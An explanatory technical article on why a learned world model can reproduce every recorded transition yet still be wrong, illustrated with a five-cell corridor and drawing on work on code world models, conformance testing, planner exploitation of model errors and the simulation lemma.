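# Why a learned world model can fit all observed data and still be wrong, and how counterexample search exposes the gap

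## What is a learned world model, and when does it count as correct?

A world model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and any reward. Agents that play games, control robots or operate websites can use one to compare courses of action before choosing. A learned world model is built from records of past interaction, sometimes with a written description of the environment. These records rarely cover every case, so the model can reproduce all of them exactly and still be wrong about a case that nobody recorded.

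"World model" has several meanings. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that computer-vision researchers often use the term for video generators, while people who build language agents may mean a simulation in text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a world model imitates two mathematical functions, and correctness has an exact meaning.

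### States, actions and the two functions

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3, a key lies in cell 1 and the exit is in cell 5. The agent's three actions are left, right and use. "Use" in cell 1 takes the key. "Use" in cell 5 ends the episode (one run from start to finish) with a reward of 1, but only if the agent has the key. In all other cases "use" does nothing, and a step into either end wall leaves the agent where it is.

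A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the corridor, the state is the agent's cell and whether it has the key, so there are 5 × 2 = 10 states. With three actions in each state, there are 30 state-action pairs.

Two functions describe this environment completely. The transition function T gives the next state: s′ = T(s, a). The reward function R gives the reward r for the step and a flag d for whether the episode is over: (r, d) = R(s, a, s′). In Python the corridor fits in a few lines (its rewards happen not to depend on the next state, so R leaves that out):

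```
def T(cell, key, action):
    if action == "left":
        return max(cell - 1, 1), key
    if action == "right":
        return min(cell + 1, 5), key
    if action == "use" and cell == 1:
        return cell, True
    return cell, key

def R(cell, key, action):
    if action == "use" and cell == 5 and key:
        return 1, True
    return 0, False
```

The corridor is finite. It is also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When the result also depends on chance, T has to give a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state.

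A learned world model consists of a transition model T̂ and a reward model R̂, which imitate the real transition and reward functions. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write the two as separate Python functions. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, put the same information into a single function, step(s, a), which returns the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag.

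### What a planner does with the model

A planner is a search procedure that runs inside the model. Breadth-first search, about the simplest, computes the result of each action from the current state, then of every sequence of two actions, and so on until some sequence ends in reward. In the corridor, with the true functions, it stops at a sequence of eight actions: left, left, use, right four times, use. Larger problems need a more selective search. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations, mostly the promising ones.

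This search takes no actions in the real environment, which is useful when real actions are slow or expensive. But the planner relies entirely on the model's predictions, so it can choose bad actions if those predictions are wrong. Lehrach and colleagues therefore describe one advantage of their method, the avoidance of illegal moves, as "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model".

The planner contributes separately from the model, and an experiment in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much. In the Schema system, a language model writes a program for an unfamiliar game and then searches that program for good moves. The games came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On one level, the agent had a program that matched all 252 transitions recorded so far, but the experimenters had removed its search tools. It worked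 out the route by hand and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

### Programs and neural networks

A code world model is an executable program like the one above, usually written by a language model. A neural world model is a network with many parameters, which training adjusts until the network's predictions come close to the record. Networks in the well-known Dreamer family first compress each observation into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and then predict how z changes under an action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that the test of these latent states is whether they support good behaviour, not whether they predict future observations. A language model can also serve as the world model directly, by predicting the next state in text each time the planner needs one.

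The two kinds tend to go wrong differently. A network is typically slightly wrong in many places. In a rollout, where each prediction becomes the input for the next, those small errors compound; *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the growth as multiplicative. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one-step accuracies of about 99% for language models trained on structured text environments. If errors were independent, a 20-step rollout at that accuracy would be entirely right only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power 20).

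A program can be exactly right almost everywhere and completely wrong in one small region. If it omits a rule, every prediction that doesn't involve that rule may still be perfect, over any number of steps. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) contrasts this pattern with the usual picture of error in neural models. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of model directly. In one of its simulated worlds, compiled code reproduced all eight 20-step rollouts exactly, while a language model that predicted the same rollouts state by state reproduced none and first went wrong at about the second step. The experimenters had supplied the rules in writing, so this comparison measures how faithfully each kind of model carries out known rules, not how well it does the harder job of discovering them.

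Programs are also easier to repair. When a rollout fails, a person or a language model can read the transition rule and edit it, whereas a network needs retraining (*VisualPatchWorld*, 2026). But somebody has to write a new program for each environment, and the environment must have rules that can be written as code. Li and colleagues recommend code for game rules, software interfaces and similar cases, and learned or prompted language models where the dynamics depend on common sense or on the many rare cases of web behaviour.

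### Four different demands

People who call a world model accurate may have any of four things in mind.

The weakest criterion is data consistency, which means that the model reproduces every recorded transition and reward exactly. For each record (s, a, r, s′, d), T̂(s, a) must equal s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) must equal (r, d). Tang and colleagues impose this as a constraint called "fit data". Zeng and colleagues collect the mismatches between program and history and require that there be none. Dainese and colleagues call a model "correctly synthesized" once it reproduces every transition in the dataset, but this term can mislead because the dataset is only a sample.

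In practice, data-consistency is often the test a model must pass before a planner may use it. Lehrach and colleagues turn each recorded transition into automatic tests and ask the language model for corrections until all the tests pass or the budget runs out. Some tests accept incomplete predictions. The checker in *Tycho* (2026), another system for ARC-AGI-3, accepted a program on all 394 transitions that it graded for one game, but on 20 of them the program had marked parts of the screen as unknown, so the strict score was 94.92%. Both figures cover only moves that the agent made. *Tycho* suggests that a stronger audit would compare the program with the game on branches the agent never took.

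A stricter standard requires the model to agree with the real environment on every state-action pair the agent could ever reach, recorded or not. This is what "correct" means when used without qualification. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) uses the term "verified-vs-correct gap" for the difference between passing the acceptance test and being right in the states the planner visits.

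Requiring agreement on all pairs that the program can represent would be stricter than necessary, because some of those pairs can never occur. Suppose a corridor program kept one flag for "the agent has the key" and another for "the key lies in cell 1". It could represent 20 states and 60 pairs. But the key is always in exactly one of those places, so the agent can still reach only 10 states and 30 pairs. The program's predictions for the other 30 pairs don't affect any plan that starts from a reachable state.

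The fourth demand, that a model be good enough for planning, differs in kind because it depends on the task and the planner. A model meets it if the plans a planner finds with it get as much reward in the real environment as the plans it would find with the true functions. Suppose a corridor model is right except for one state-action pair, where it predicts that "use" in cell 4 makes the agent drop the key. The model is incorrect, but no shortest route involves "use" in cell 4, so breadth-first search returns the same eight actions as before. If the record contained that action in that cell, the model would also fail to be data-consistent, but the search would still return an optimal plan.

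Real systems show the same separation. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for environments that the agent could only partly see. The environments were small enough to check a program on every reachable pair. Block, a toy world where a gripper moves along a row and stacks blocks, has 423,360 such pairs. The real gripper stops at the end of the row. The 780 steps of recorded demonstrations never push the gripper against an end, so a program in which it wraps around to the other side fits them equally well. That program is wrong on 70,560 pairs, exactly a sixth of the total. The agent earned no reward in the eleven test episodes where it planned with such a program.

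In Lava, a grid with a deadly column, stepping into lava ends the episode in the real environment, but in the incorrect programs the agent can't enter it. Five of ten runs ended with such a program. These programs earned 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for the five correct ones, but five runs on each side are too few for that difference to mean much. One incorrect program earned more than three of the correct ones despite being wrong on 1,260 transition entries and 8,064 reward entries. Six and colleagues show that the best action is the same in every state under either version, because walking into lava is a bad idea in both.

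*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines one form of "good enough" precisely. Many planners use a value function v, which estimates the future reward from each state, and revise it with the quantity r + γv(s′). Here r is the reward for a step, s′ is the next state, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same revisions for every policy and value function in those sets. If the sets are large enough, only the true model is equivalent to the environment. The Lava programs are not equivalent to it for a policy that walks into lava. That step is worth 0 in the real environment, but the programs leave the agent in place, which makes the step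 worth γv(s). So a model can be good enough to plan with and still fail this test for policies that no sensible planner would choose.

A neural world model's accuracy at predicting one step ahead may correlate only weakly with how well an agent performs when using it, according to earlier work cited in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

A correct model does not guarantee good play either. In Four rooms, another of the environments, 40 of the language model's 49 first-attempt programs were exact, yet the agent's average return in that condition was 0.049, where the best possible is 0.639. Six and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited search and its difficulty in working out where it was. Those limits can't fully explain the low return, because the same planner earned 0.379 with the true functions. Some of the remaining gap may come from the programs' guesses about how episodes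 start, which the check for exactness did not cover.

### Candidates, counterexamples and the recorded episode

A learner chooses its model from a candidate class, the set of all models it could output. This class could be all the possible parameter settings of a neural network, or all the programs a code-writing language model might write. The version space is the set of candidates consistent with the data so far, and new data can only remove candidates from it.

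A separate assumption, called realizability, is that the true environment is among the candidates. Tang and colleagues need it for their guarantee that an agent will reach its goal. If a learner could only propose "the exit always opens" and "the exit never opens", no amount of data from the corridor would lead it to the truth.

A counterexample is a real transition or reward that the current model predicts wrongly. Zeng and colleagues give an example from an ARC-AGI-3 game, in which the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. *OPINE-World* (2026), another system for the same games, treats every such wrong prediction as a counterexample for the next candidate program to explain. The word comes from program synthesis, where a checker tests a proposed program against a written specification. An agent in an unknown environment has no specification, so its counterexamples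 have to come from actions it actually takes. A disagreement between two candidate models is not yet a counterexample. Replacing the current model after a counterexample is called a refinement.

Now suppose that the only record of the corridor is one successful episode:

| Step | Cell | Has key | Action | Next cell | Has key after | Reward | Episode over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no | left | 2 | no | 0 | no |
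| 2 | 2 | no | left | 1 | no | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | no | use | 1 | yes | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | right | 2 | yes | 0 | no |
| 5 | 2 | yes | right | 3 | yes | 0 | no |
| 6 | 3 | yes | right | 4 | yes | 0 | no |
| 7 | 4 | yes | right | 5 | yes | 0 | no |
| 8 | 5 | yes | use | 5 | yes | 1 | yes |

The eight steps cover 8 of the 30 pairs. Suppose the candidate class contains three programs that differ only in their rule for the exit: "the exit never opens", "the exit needs the key" and "the exit always opens". Step 8 eliminates the first, leaving two candidates in the version space. "The exit needs the key" is the program printed above, and it is correct. "The exit always opens" is the same program with "and key" removed from the reward function. The two agree on 29 pairs, including all eight in the record, and differ only on "use" in cell 5 without the key.

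## Why can a model match every recorded transition and still be wrong?

The corridor record left only two candidates because the class contained only three. A learner that starts with a wider class is left with far more.

### Counting the models that fit

The most permissive candidate class for the corridor consists of all tables with one row for each of the 30 state-action pairs, where a row can hold any outcome. An outcome is one of the 10 states or the end of the episode, together with a reward of 0 or 1, so each row has 11 × 2 = 22 possibilities. The recorded episode fixes 8 rows and leaves 22 open. With 22 possibilities for each of the 22 open rows, 22^22 tables (about 3.4 × 10^29) reproduce the record exactly, and only one of them is correct.

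A learner that picked one of these tables at random would have a 1/22 chance of getting each unrecorded pair right, so on average it would get one of the 22 right. Each newly recorded pair divides the number of tables that fit the data by 22, but it doesn't constrain the other rows. Nothing in a table links one row to another, so the learner would need a record of all 30 pairs to narrow the tables to one.

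Real learners do much better, but only because they favor some tables over others. Suppose the learner assumes that left and right always move the agent one cell, stop at the end walls and never earn a reward. That settles 14 of the 22 open pairs with no new data, and 22^8 tables still fit, about 5.5 × 10^10. If the learner also assumes that "use" does nothing outside cells 1 and 5, two pairs stay open and 484 tables fit.

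These assumptions narrow the candidate class. A learner can also keep a wide class and rank its members by a prior, a preference among models held before seeing any data. For programs, a natural prior favours short code. The corridor's rules take about a dozen lines, while nearly all of the 3.4 × 10^29 tables would need a long list of special cases, so this prior ranks most of them low. But it favours the wrong one of the last two, because "the exit always opens" takes less code than "the exit needs the key". Leaving out a rule usually shortens a program, so favouring short code is a poor way to avoid missing rules.

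A language model has another sort of prior, from the text it was trained on. Aguilar Martín had language models write programs for three games from sample play, without the written rules. For a 6 × 6 version of tic-tac-toe in which four in a row wins, two of five attempts reproduced the sample, apparently because the model recognised the game. None of the five attempts at army5x5a, a chess-like game first published after the model's training data ended, reproduced the sample, and neither did any of the five at Trike, a little-known board game. When asked directly, the model answered that it did not reliably know Trike's rules, but it still wrote definite rules into the program, and they were wrong.

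### Rules that the sample misses

The count of models that fit does not give the chance that a particular error will survive. Aguilar Martín gives that chance exactly for one common kind of error, a missing rule.

Let M be the true model, and let M′ be the same model without one of its rules. Draw N episodes independently from one policy. The rule's rarity r is the probability that a single episode triggers it, meaning that the episode contains at least one input where M and M′ give different outputs. Then:

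- The probability that all N episodes miss the rule is (1 − r)^N.
- If they all miss it, any score that depends on a model only through its outputs at the sampled inputs is the same for M and M′.

One episode misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. If they all miss it, M and M′ give the same output at every sampled input. A score of the kind described is computed only from those outputs and the record, so it is the same for both models.

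Such scores include accuracy on the sample, the number of failed tests, the likelihood of the data and the usual training losses of neural networks. They do not include program length or agreement with a written rulebook. So any learner that prefers M, however capable, must get that preference from a prior or a specification.

Suppose we add 40 random episodes, each cut off after three actions, to the corridor's one successful episode. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, only one (right, right, use) tries the exit without the key, so r = 1/27. The probability that all 40 episodes miss it is (26/27)^40, or about 0.22. If they do, the record is still consistent with both "the exit needs the key" and "the exit always opens".

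Aguilar Martín built a larger case from army5x5a, a game in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. In the modified version, if both generals are alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would end in a draw. Random games reach this limit 5.2% of the time, but the players usually have equal numbers of pieces, so the rule changes nothing. The added rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, so r = 0.0253. With N = 40, the chance that none of the games is decided by the rule is about 0.36.

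Changing the move limit changes the rarity. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Move limit | Rarity r in random play | Chance that 40 games all miss the rule | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.107 | 0.01 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.36 | 117 |
| 120 | 0.011 | 0.63 | about 260 |
| 140 | 0.007 | 0.77 | about 450 |

The tiebreak is equally simple to state in every row. How rarely it comes up depends on both the rule and the sampling policy, and a policy that tried to prolong games would trigger it more often.

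In each of twenty runs, a language model received rules that omitted the tiebreak, along with a sample of 40 random games, and had to write a program that reproduced the sample. As expected, no program passed in the ten runs where the tiebreak decided a game in the sample, while nine passed in the ten runs where the tiebreak never came up. The tenth program in that group got the rest of the game wrong. The formula predicts that about seven of twenty samples would contain no game decided by the tiebreak, and the observed ten is within the range of chance.

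Only new episodes count towards N. The language model in this pipeline could correct its program several times, but always against the same games, so the corrections did not lower the chance of a miss.

### What a fresh test adds

Testing the finished program on 40 new random games lowers the chance that the tiebreak goes unsampled from 0.36 to 0.13.

A fresh test also gives a guarantee about errors nobody has thought of. Suppose the finished program makes an error in a fraction μ of episodes under the test policy, and the test detects any error in an episode it samples. The program passes N fresh episodes with probability (1 − μ)^N, which is at most e^(−μN). If μ is larger than ln(1/δ)/N, where ln is the natural logarithm, that probability is below δ. For N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0015, so a program that errs in more than 0.15% of such games has less than a 5% chance of passing.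 With only 40 games, the bound is 0.075, three times the frequency of the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín states this result for the part of a game model that infers hidden information, but the argument applies whatever the program predicts.

The guarantee requires the program to be finished before the test games are drawn. If the same games shaped the program, the learner may have chosen it because it happened to fit them, so the guarantee has to cover every program the learner could have chosen. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, and allowing for all of them raises the bound to ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N. For a program of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, and 2,000 games, the bound is about 3.5, which is useless as a limit on a fraction. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take nearly 700,000 games.

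The more serious limitation is that μ describes the test policy. In random corridor episodes of eight actions, only one of the 3^8 = 6,561 possible sequences fetches the key and opens the exit. The candidate "the exit never opens" is therefore wrong in one random episode out of 6,561 on average, and it passes a test of 2,000 episodes with probability 0.74. Its error rate is within the bound of 0.0015, but an agent that takes the shortest route to the exit encounters the error every time.

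In general, if the test policy chooses uniformly among at most b actions and episodes last at most d actions, another policy can encounter errors up to b^d times as often. In the corridor, that factor raises the bound from 0.0015 to about 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Aguilar Martín finds the same for Leduc poker, a small card game in which players have at most three choices and make at most eight moves. The factor is again 6,561, so even 8,000 random test games put no limit on how often some other policy would encounter an error. If a strong player supplies half of those games, the bound for that player's own games is 0.00075. But this requires already having a strong player for the true game, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have.

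Choosing the data actively doesn't remove the restriction. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that has ready-made skills, such as stacking one object on another, but doesn't know when each skill works or what it changes. The system tries sequences of skills, aiming for a mix of successes and failures and for pairs of skills it has rarely tried together. It uses the results to build a symbolic model of each skill's preconditions and effects. The paper's first theorem establishes a form of data consistency: once the system has resolved every conflict it detects, the model correctly classifies every observed execution as a success or a failure.

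Their second theorem concerns executions that the robot has not observed. Let H be a fixed, finite class of models, and suppose the robot collects K episodes of n steps each. The average error of the learned model is at most ε with probability at least

1 − |H| (e^(−Kmε) + K(m − 1)β(k)).

Steps within an episode depend on one another, so the proof in effect counts only steps that lie k apart, of which each episode has m = ⌊n/k⌋. β(k) limits the dependence that remains between them. Setting k = n gives m = 1 and removes the dependence term, so the chance of failure is at most |H|e^(−Kε). For a class of a million models, an average error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability requires about 1,700 episodes. A class of 10^12 models requires about 3,100, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the class size. The theorem assumes that the symbolic facts in each image are labeled correctly,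 but in practice the labels come from a vision-language model that can make mistakes.

The error is averaged over the situations the robot encounters while collecting its own data, so a combination of skills it never tries adds nothing to the error. An experiment in a simulated kitchen shows how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that tried skills at random. Both versions used the same learning procedure, which keeps the model consistent with the observed data, but the full system solved 74% of the easy planning problems and the random version solved 4%.

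An average also doesn't show which transitions are wrong. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for individual transitions. They offer an agent a choice between two goals that differ in how often a given transition has to occur, and infer from its first action what probability it assigns to that transition. If the agent acts optimally on such goals of up to n steps, the inferred probability is within 1/(2(n + 1)) of the true one, or about 0.045 for n = 10. However, the procedure requires the true probability as an input, so it can test an agent in a known environment, but the agent can't use it to find its own mistakes.

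### Rewards that nobody has seen

A record usually constrains the reward model much less than the transition model. If the corridor record stopped before its last step, it would contain seven transitions, all with reward 0. Even given the true transition function, the learner would still have to predict a reward and an end-of-episode flag for 23 unrecorded pairs. With four possible combinations for each pair, 4^23 (about 7 × 10^13) reward models fit the record.

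The simplest of these models predicts that the reward is always 0 and that no episode ever ends. A planner that uses it assigns every plan the same value of 0. Other models give the reward for "use" in cell 4, for walking into the left-hand wall, or for both, and all of them fit the record equally well.

Movement is easier to learn than reward because its rules repeat. Under the mild assumption that cells behave alike, one step to the right is some evidence about what "right" does in other cells. The seven zeros are much weaker evidence about where the goal is. Most actions in most environments produce no reward, so almost any sensible reward model predicts those zeros, including models that place the goal in completely different cells. Random exploration may also take a long time to find a nonzero reward. In the corridor, it finds the reward in one of every 6,561 eight-action episodes, on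 average.

Board games have the same imbalance. A game of 100 moves provides 100 checks on how the pieces move, but only one on who wins. The tiebreak in army5x5a is a rule about winning, so a program that omits it can move every piece correctly and still report the wrong result. Until an agent has seen a reward, it has to base its reward model on something other than the record, such as a written goal or an assumption that the goal can be reached.

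### Machines of unknown size

All these counts are finite because the corridor has ten states and the agent can see which one it is in. In 1956 Edward Moore considered a machine whose internal state is hidden, so an experimenter can only feed in inputs and watch the outputs. He proved that if the number of internal states is also unknown, no finite experiment can determine the machine's rules, because some different machine would have produced the same results.

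*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives the modern form of the argument. A faulty machine can pass any finite set of tests. If the longest test has N inputs, the machine can behave as expected for N inputs and differently afterwards. In the corridor, such a machine might have a hidden counter and swap left and right after the hundredth action. The agent could record any number of episodes of fewer than a hundred actions without exposing the fault.

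If the specification has n states and the real machine has at most m, a finite set of tests can catch every possible difference between them. But the known methods for constructing these tests produce sets that grow exponentially in m − n. Moore's example was a combination lock, which opens only after one particular sequence of inputs, so the experimenter may have to try every combination. A small bound on m is also hard to justify in practice, because one additional yes-or-no variable inside the machine can double its number of states.

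Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that a tester can reach every state of the real machine by following one of a known set of input sequences and then at most k further inputs. The machine may have many unexpected states, provided they are all close to familiar ones. Two widely used methods of generating tests are complete under this assumption, and three others are not always complete. The corridor easily satisfies the assumption, since the recorded episode visits eight of the ten states and the other two (cells 4 and 5 without the key) are one and two steps from the start. A learner can treat the candidate model as the specification and the environment as the machine under test, but it still needs some reason to believe that k is small.

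### When a good fit does imply correctness

A perfect fit implies correctness when every candidate that fits the record agrees with the environment on every reachable pair. This is guaranteed if the record covers all those pairs, but a narrow candidate class can achieve it with much less data. Of the three candidates for the corridor's exit, one more episode (right, right, use) that tries the exit without the key would leave only one. That episode adds three new pairs, so the record would then cover 11 of the 30. But this relies on realizability. If the real exit also needed, say, two consecutive uses of the key in some untried situation, the remaining candidate would be wrong and still fit the record.

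Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check in full. Aguilar Martín took a program that had reproduced its sample of random games and compared it with the true game on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions. The program matched the true game on every next position, on which positions end the game, on every result and on the legal moves in every unfinished position. It differed only in listing legal moves for 880 finished positions. A planner never uses the list of legal moves after the game is over, so these differences have no effect.

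The comparison proves that one program was correct. It doesn't support the paper's claim that passing the sampled test certifies correctness for tic-tac-toe, because the sample was too small to expose every incorrect program. Forty random games, the sample size in the wider experiments, contain at most 360 moves, so they cover at most about 2% of the transitions. The program was right about the rest because the language model almost certainly knew tic-tac-toe already.

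Enumerating every position is impractical for larger games; Trike has more than three million reachable positions on a board of side 6. Aguilar Martín instead compared each program's accuracy on randomly sampled positions with its accuracy on positions that a planner visited. The games were 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe, army5x5a without the tiebreak and Trike, this time with complete written rules. Two language models made five attempts at each game, and 23 of the 30 programs passed the test on sampled positions. For those 23, the two accuracies never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, and for most they were equal. The programs with serious errors failed the test.

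This result probably occurred because the written rules left the language model little to guess, and because the rules of these games apply so often that a mistake in one soon causes a mismatch. For example, among the invented Connect Four rules that strongly affected play, the rarest decided 12% of random games, so the probability that 40 games would all miss it is 0.006. The tiebreak in army5x5a is about five times rarer. When the written rules also omitted it, programs with a real error began to pass.

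## When does an unseen error matter for planning?

"The exit always opens" fits the whole corridor record and is wrong about only one of the 30 state-action pairs, yet a planner that uses this model runs into the error at once. Breadth-first search now returns the plan right, right, use. The agent walks to cell 5 and tries the exit without the key, and nothing happens. Even if it then switches to the correct model, it has to walk four cells to the key, take it, walk four cells back and use the exit, for a total of 3 + 10 = 13 steps instead of 8. If it keeps the wrong model, its new plan from cell 5 is "use", which it repeats forever.

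The agent in the recorded episode never tried the exit without the key, but the planner tries this immediately because the error makes a three-step route look like a solution.

### Why planners run into errors

A world model is trained on data from one way of acting, such as random play or an expert's demonstrations. A planner acts differently, and its search also covers many situations the agent never ends up in. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner queries the model on the states that candidate actions reach, which generally lie outside the training data.

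Choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward favors plans that the model overrates. The prediction alone doesn't show whether a plan scores high because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose that none of 300 candidate plans works, and that the model wrongly predicts success for each with probability 1%, independently. A plan picked at random would look successful 1% of the time, but the probability that at least one of the 300 looks successful is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the planner would then pick such a plan.

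More search can therefore make the result worse. On a navigation task with a neural world model, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that the success rate of the current plan fell from 0.56 after 11 rounds of search to 0.39 after 30, while its predicted cost kept falling. But in six of their 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), while the errors are small, a planner fails mainly because it never samples the right action, and a larger search exploits the errors only once they have grown.

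Errors in the other direction also do harm. If the model's rule is "the exit never opens", the planner has no reason to fetch the key and try the exit. The agent then misses the reward and may never make the observation that would correct the model.

Control engineers knew of the problem long before code world models. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter model fitted to flights near a desired path. The controller computed from that model drifts into regions where the model is bad. They also proved a bound that shows where the difficulty lies. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and ε the model's average prediction error on ν. If the planner finds the best policy π̂ for the model, then for any other policy π′,

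cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε,

where H is a constant that grows with the planning horizon. The factor c(π) is the largest ratio, over all pairs, between how often π visits a pair and how often the data contain it. A large c(π′) is unavoidable, since no learner can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are no data. The trouble comes from c(π̂), because nobody knows π̂ until the model exists. Ross and Bagnell expect this factor to be large in practice: the model may underestimate the cost of poorly sampled regions, which encourages the policy to go there. In the corridor record, "use" in cell 5 without the key has frequency 0, and the planner's policy visits it. The ratio is infinite, and the bound gives no limit at all.

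Aguilar Martín relates this problem to "objective mismatch", which Lambert and colleagues described in 2020. Training rewards accurate prediction, but the user wants good control, and improving the first does not always improve the second. The term "model exploitation" refers to the planner's part in the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) dates that term to about 2018, though it cites a 1996 control paper that uses the verb "exploit".

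### A bound from the planner's queries

Aguilar Martín proves a bound that suits the localized errors of programs. Let M be the true game and M̂ a model that agrees with it except on a set of inputs E. The planner's choices depend only on the model's answers and a random seed. Write W(M) for the expected score of an agent that plans with M, where every game scores between 0 and 1. Let μ(E) be the probability that, at some point in the game, the search queries the model on an input in E. Then

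|W(M) − W(M̂)| ≤ μ(E).

To prove it, we play the game twice with the same random seeds for the planner, the opponent and the referee, once with M as the planner's model and once with M̂. Until a query falls in E, both models return the same outputs, so the planner makes the same moves and the opponent and referee respond identically. So either both runs reach a query in E or neither does. If neither does, the games and their scores are identical. If both do, the scores differ by at most 1. Averaging over the seeds gives the bound.

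The bound depends on whether the search reaches E, even if only in simulation. It doesn't depend on the size of E or the size of the error.

Suppose the corridor agent scores 1 if it leaves within eight steps and 0 otherwise. Under the model "the exit always opens", the search queries the wrong pair with certainty, so the bound is 1. The agent does lose the full point, because it needs 13 steps. The model that is wrong only about "use" in cell 4 predicts that the agent drops the key there. Breadth-first search tries every seven-action sequence, including "left, left, use, right, right, right, use", before it finds the eight-action solution. The search therefore queries this model's wrong pair with certainty too, and the bound is again 1, but the agent loses nothing. So although a small μ(E) guarantees that an error does little harm, an error with a large μ(E) may be harmful or harmless.

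### The simulation lemma

The standard result about planning with a wrong model is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It measures a model by its worst error over all states and actions. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, where 0 means identical and 2 means completely different. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the values V and V̂ of any policy in the environment and in the model satisfy

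|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

In a single step, the model can predict a reward that is off by ε_R and put a probability of ε_T/2 on the wrong next states. The misplaced probability can change the expected value of the next state by up to ε_T/2 times the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The same error can occur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, so summing over all steps divides the one-step error by 1 − γ.

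This overcounts, because a trajectory that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions still overlap after each step and obtain

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also construct a pair of two-state environments that differ by exactly this much, so no better bound exists in terms of ε_R and ε_T.

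With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If the model's rewards are correct and ε_T is 0.01, the original lemma limits the error to 0.45 and the improved version limits it to 0.43. Both limits are useful for a neural model that is slightly wrong in many places. If the model is completely wrong about a single pair, ε_T is 2, and the limits rise to 90 and 9. Total reward in the corridor never exceeds 1, so neither limit is informative there, and neither depends on whether the error is harmful.

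For planning, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of two. Let B be the bound on the model's error in estimating a policy's value, π* the best policy in reality and π̂ the best policy in the model. The model's estimate can be too low by up to B for π* and too high by up to B for π̂. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π* in the model, it can be worse than π* in reality by up to 2B.

Lu and colleagues criticize worst-case guarantees in general because one weak transition can dominate them even if most successful trajectories never use it. Other versions of the lemma replace the worst case with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the transition error over the pairs that a policy visits inside the learned model. For the model that drops the key in cell 4, the eight-step route avoids the wrong pair, so the average is 0 and the lemma correctly gives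 a loss of 0. This is tighter than the query bound, which counts every pair the search considered. But the average depends on the policy, so nobody can compute it before the plan exists. A textbook version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories. This is close to the query bound, since two trajectories with the same random seed can differ only after the policy reaches a wrong pair.

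*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines whether a model ranks policies correctly, and defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is nearly unavoidable on any sufficiently rich set of policies, because two models will reverse at least one pair unless they agree on the whole ranking or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result holds even if the set contains only near-optimal policies.

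Ranking two policies in the wrong order may not affect planning, because the planner may never choose either one. For example, an agent that tries "use" once in cell 4 on its way to the exit succeeds in nine steps, but the model that drops the key predicts failure. The model therefore ranks this policy below one that wanders for 20 steps before leaving. Both are worse than the eight-step route, which the model still ranks first.

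Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both models. Write δ for ε_T/2. The improved simulation lemma then guarantees this if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

½ (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

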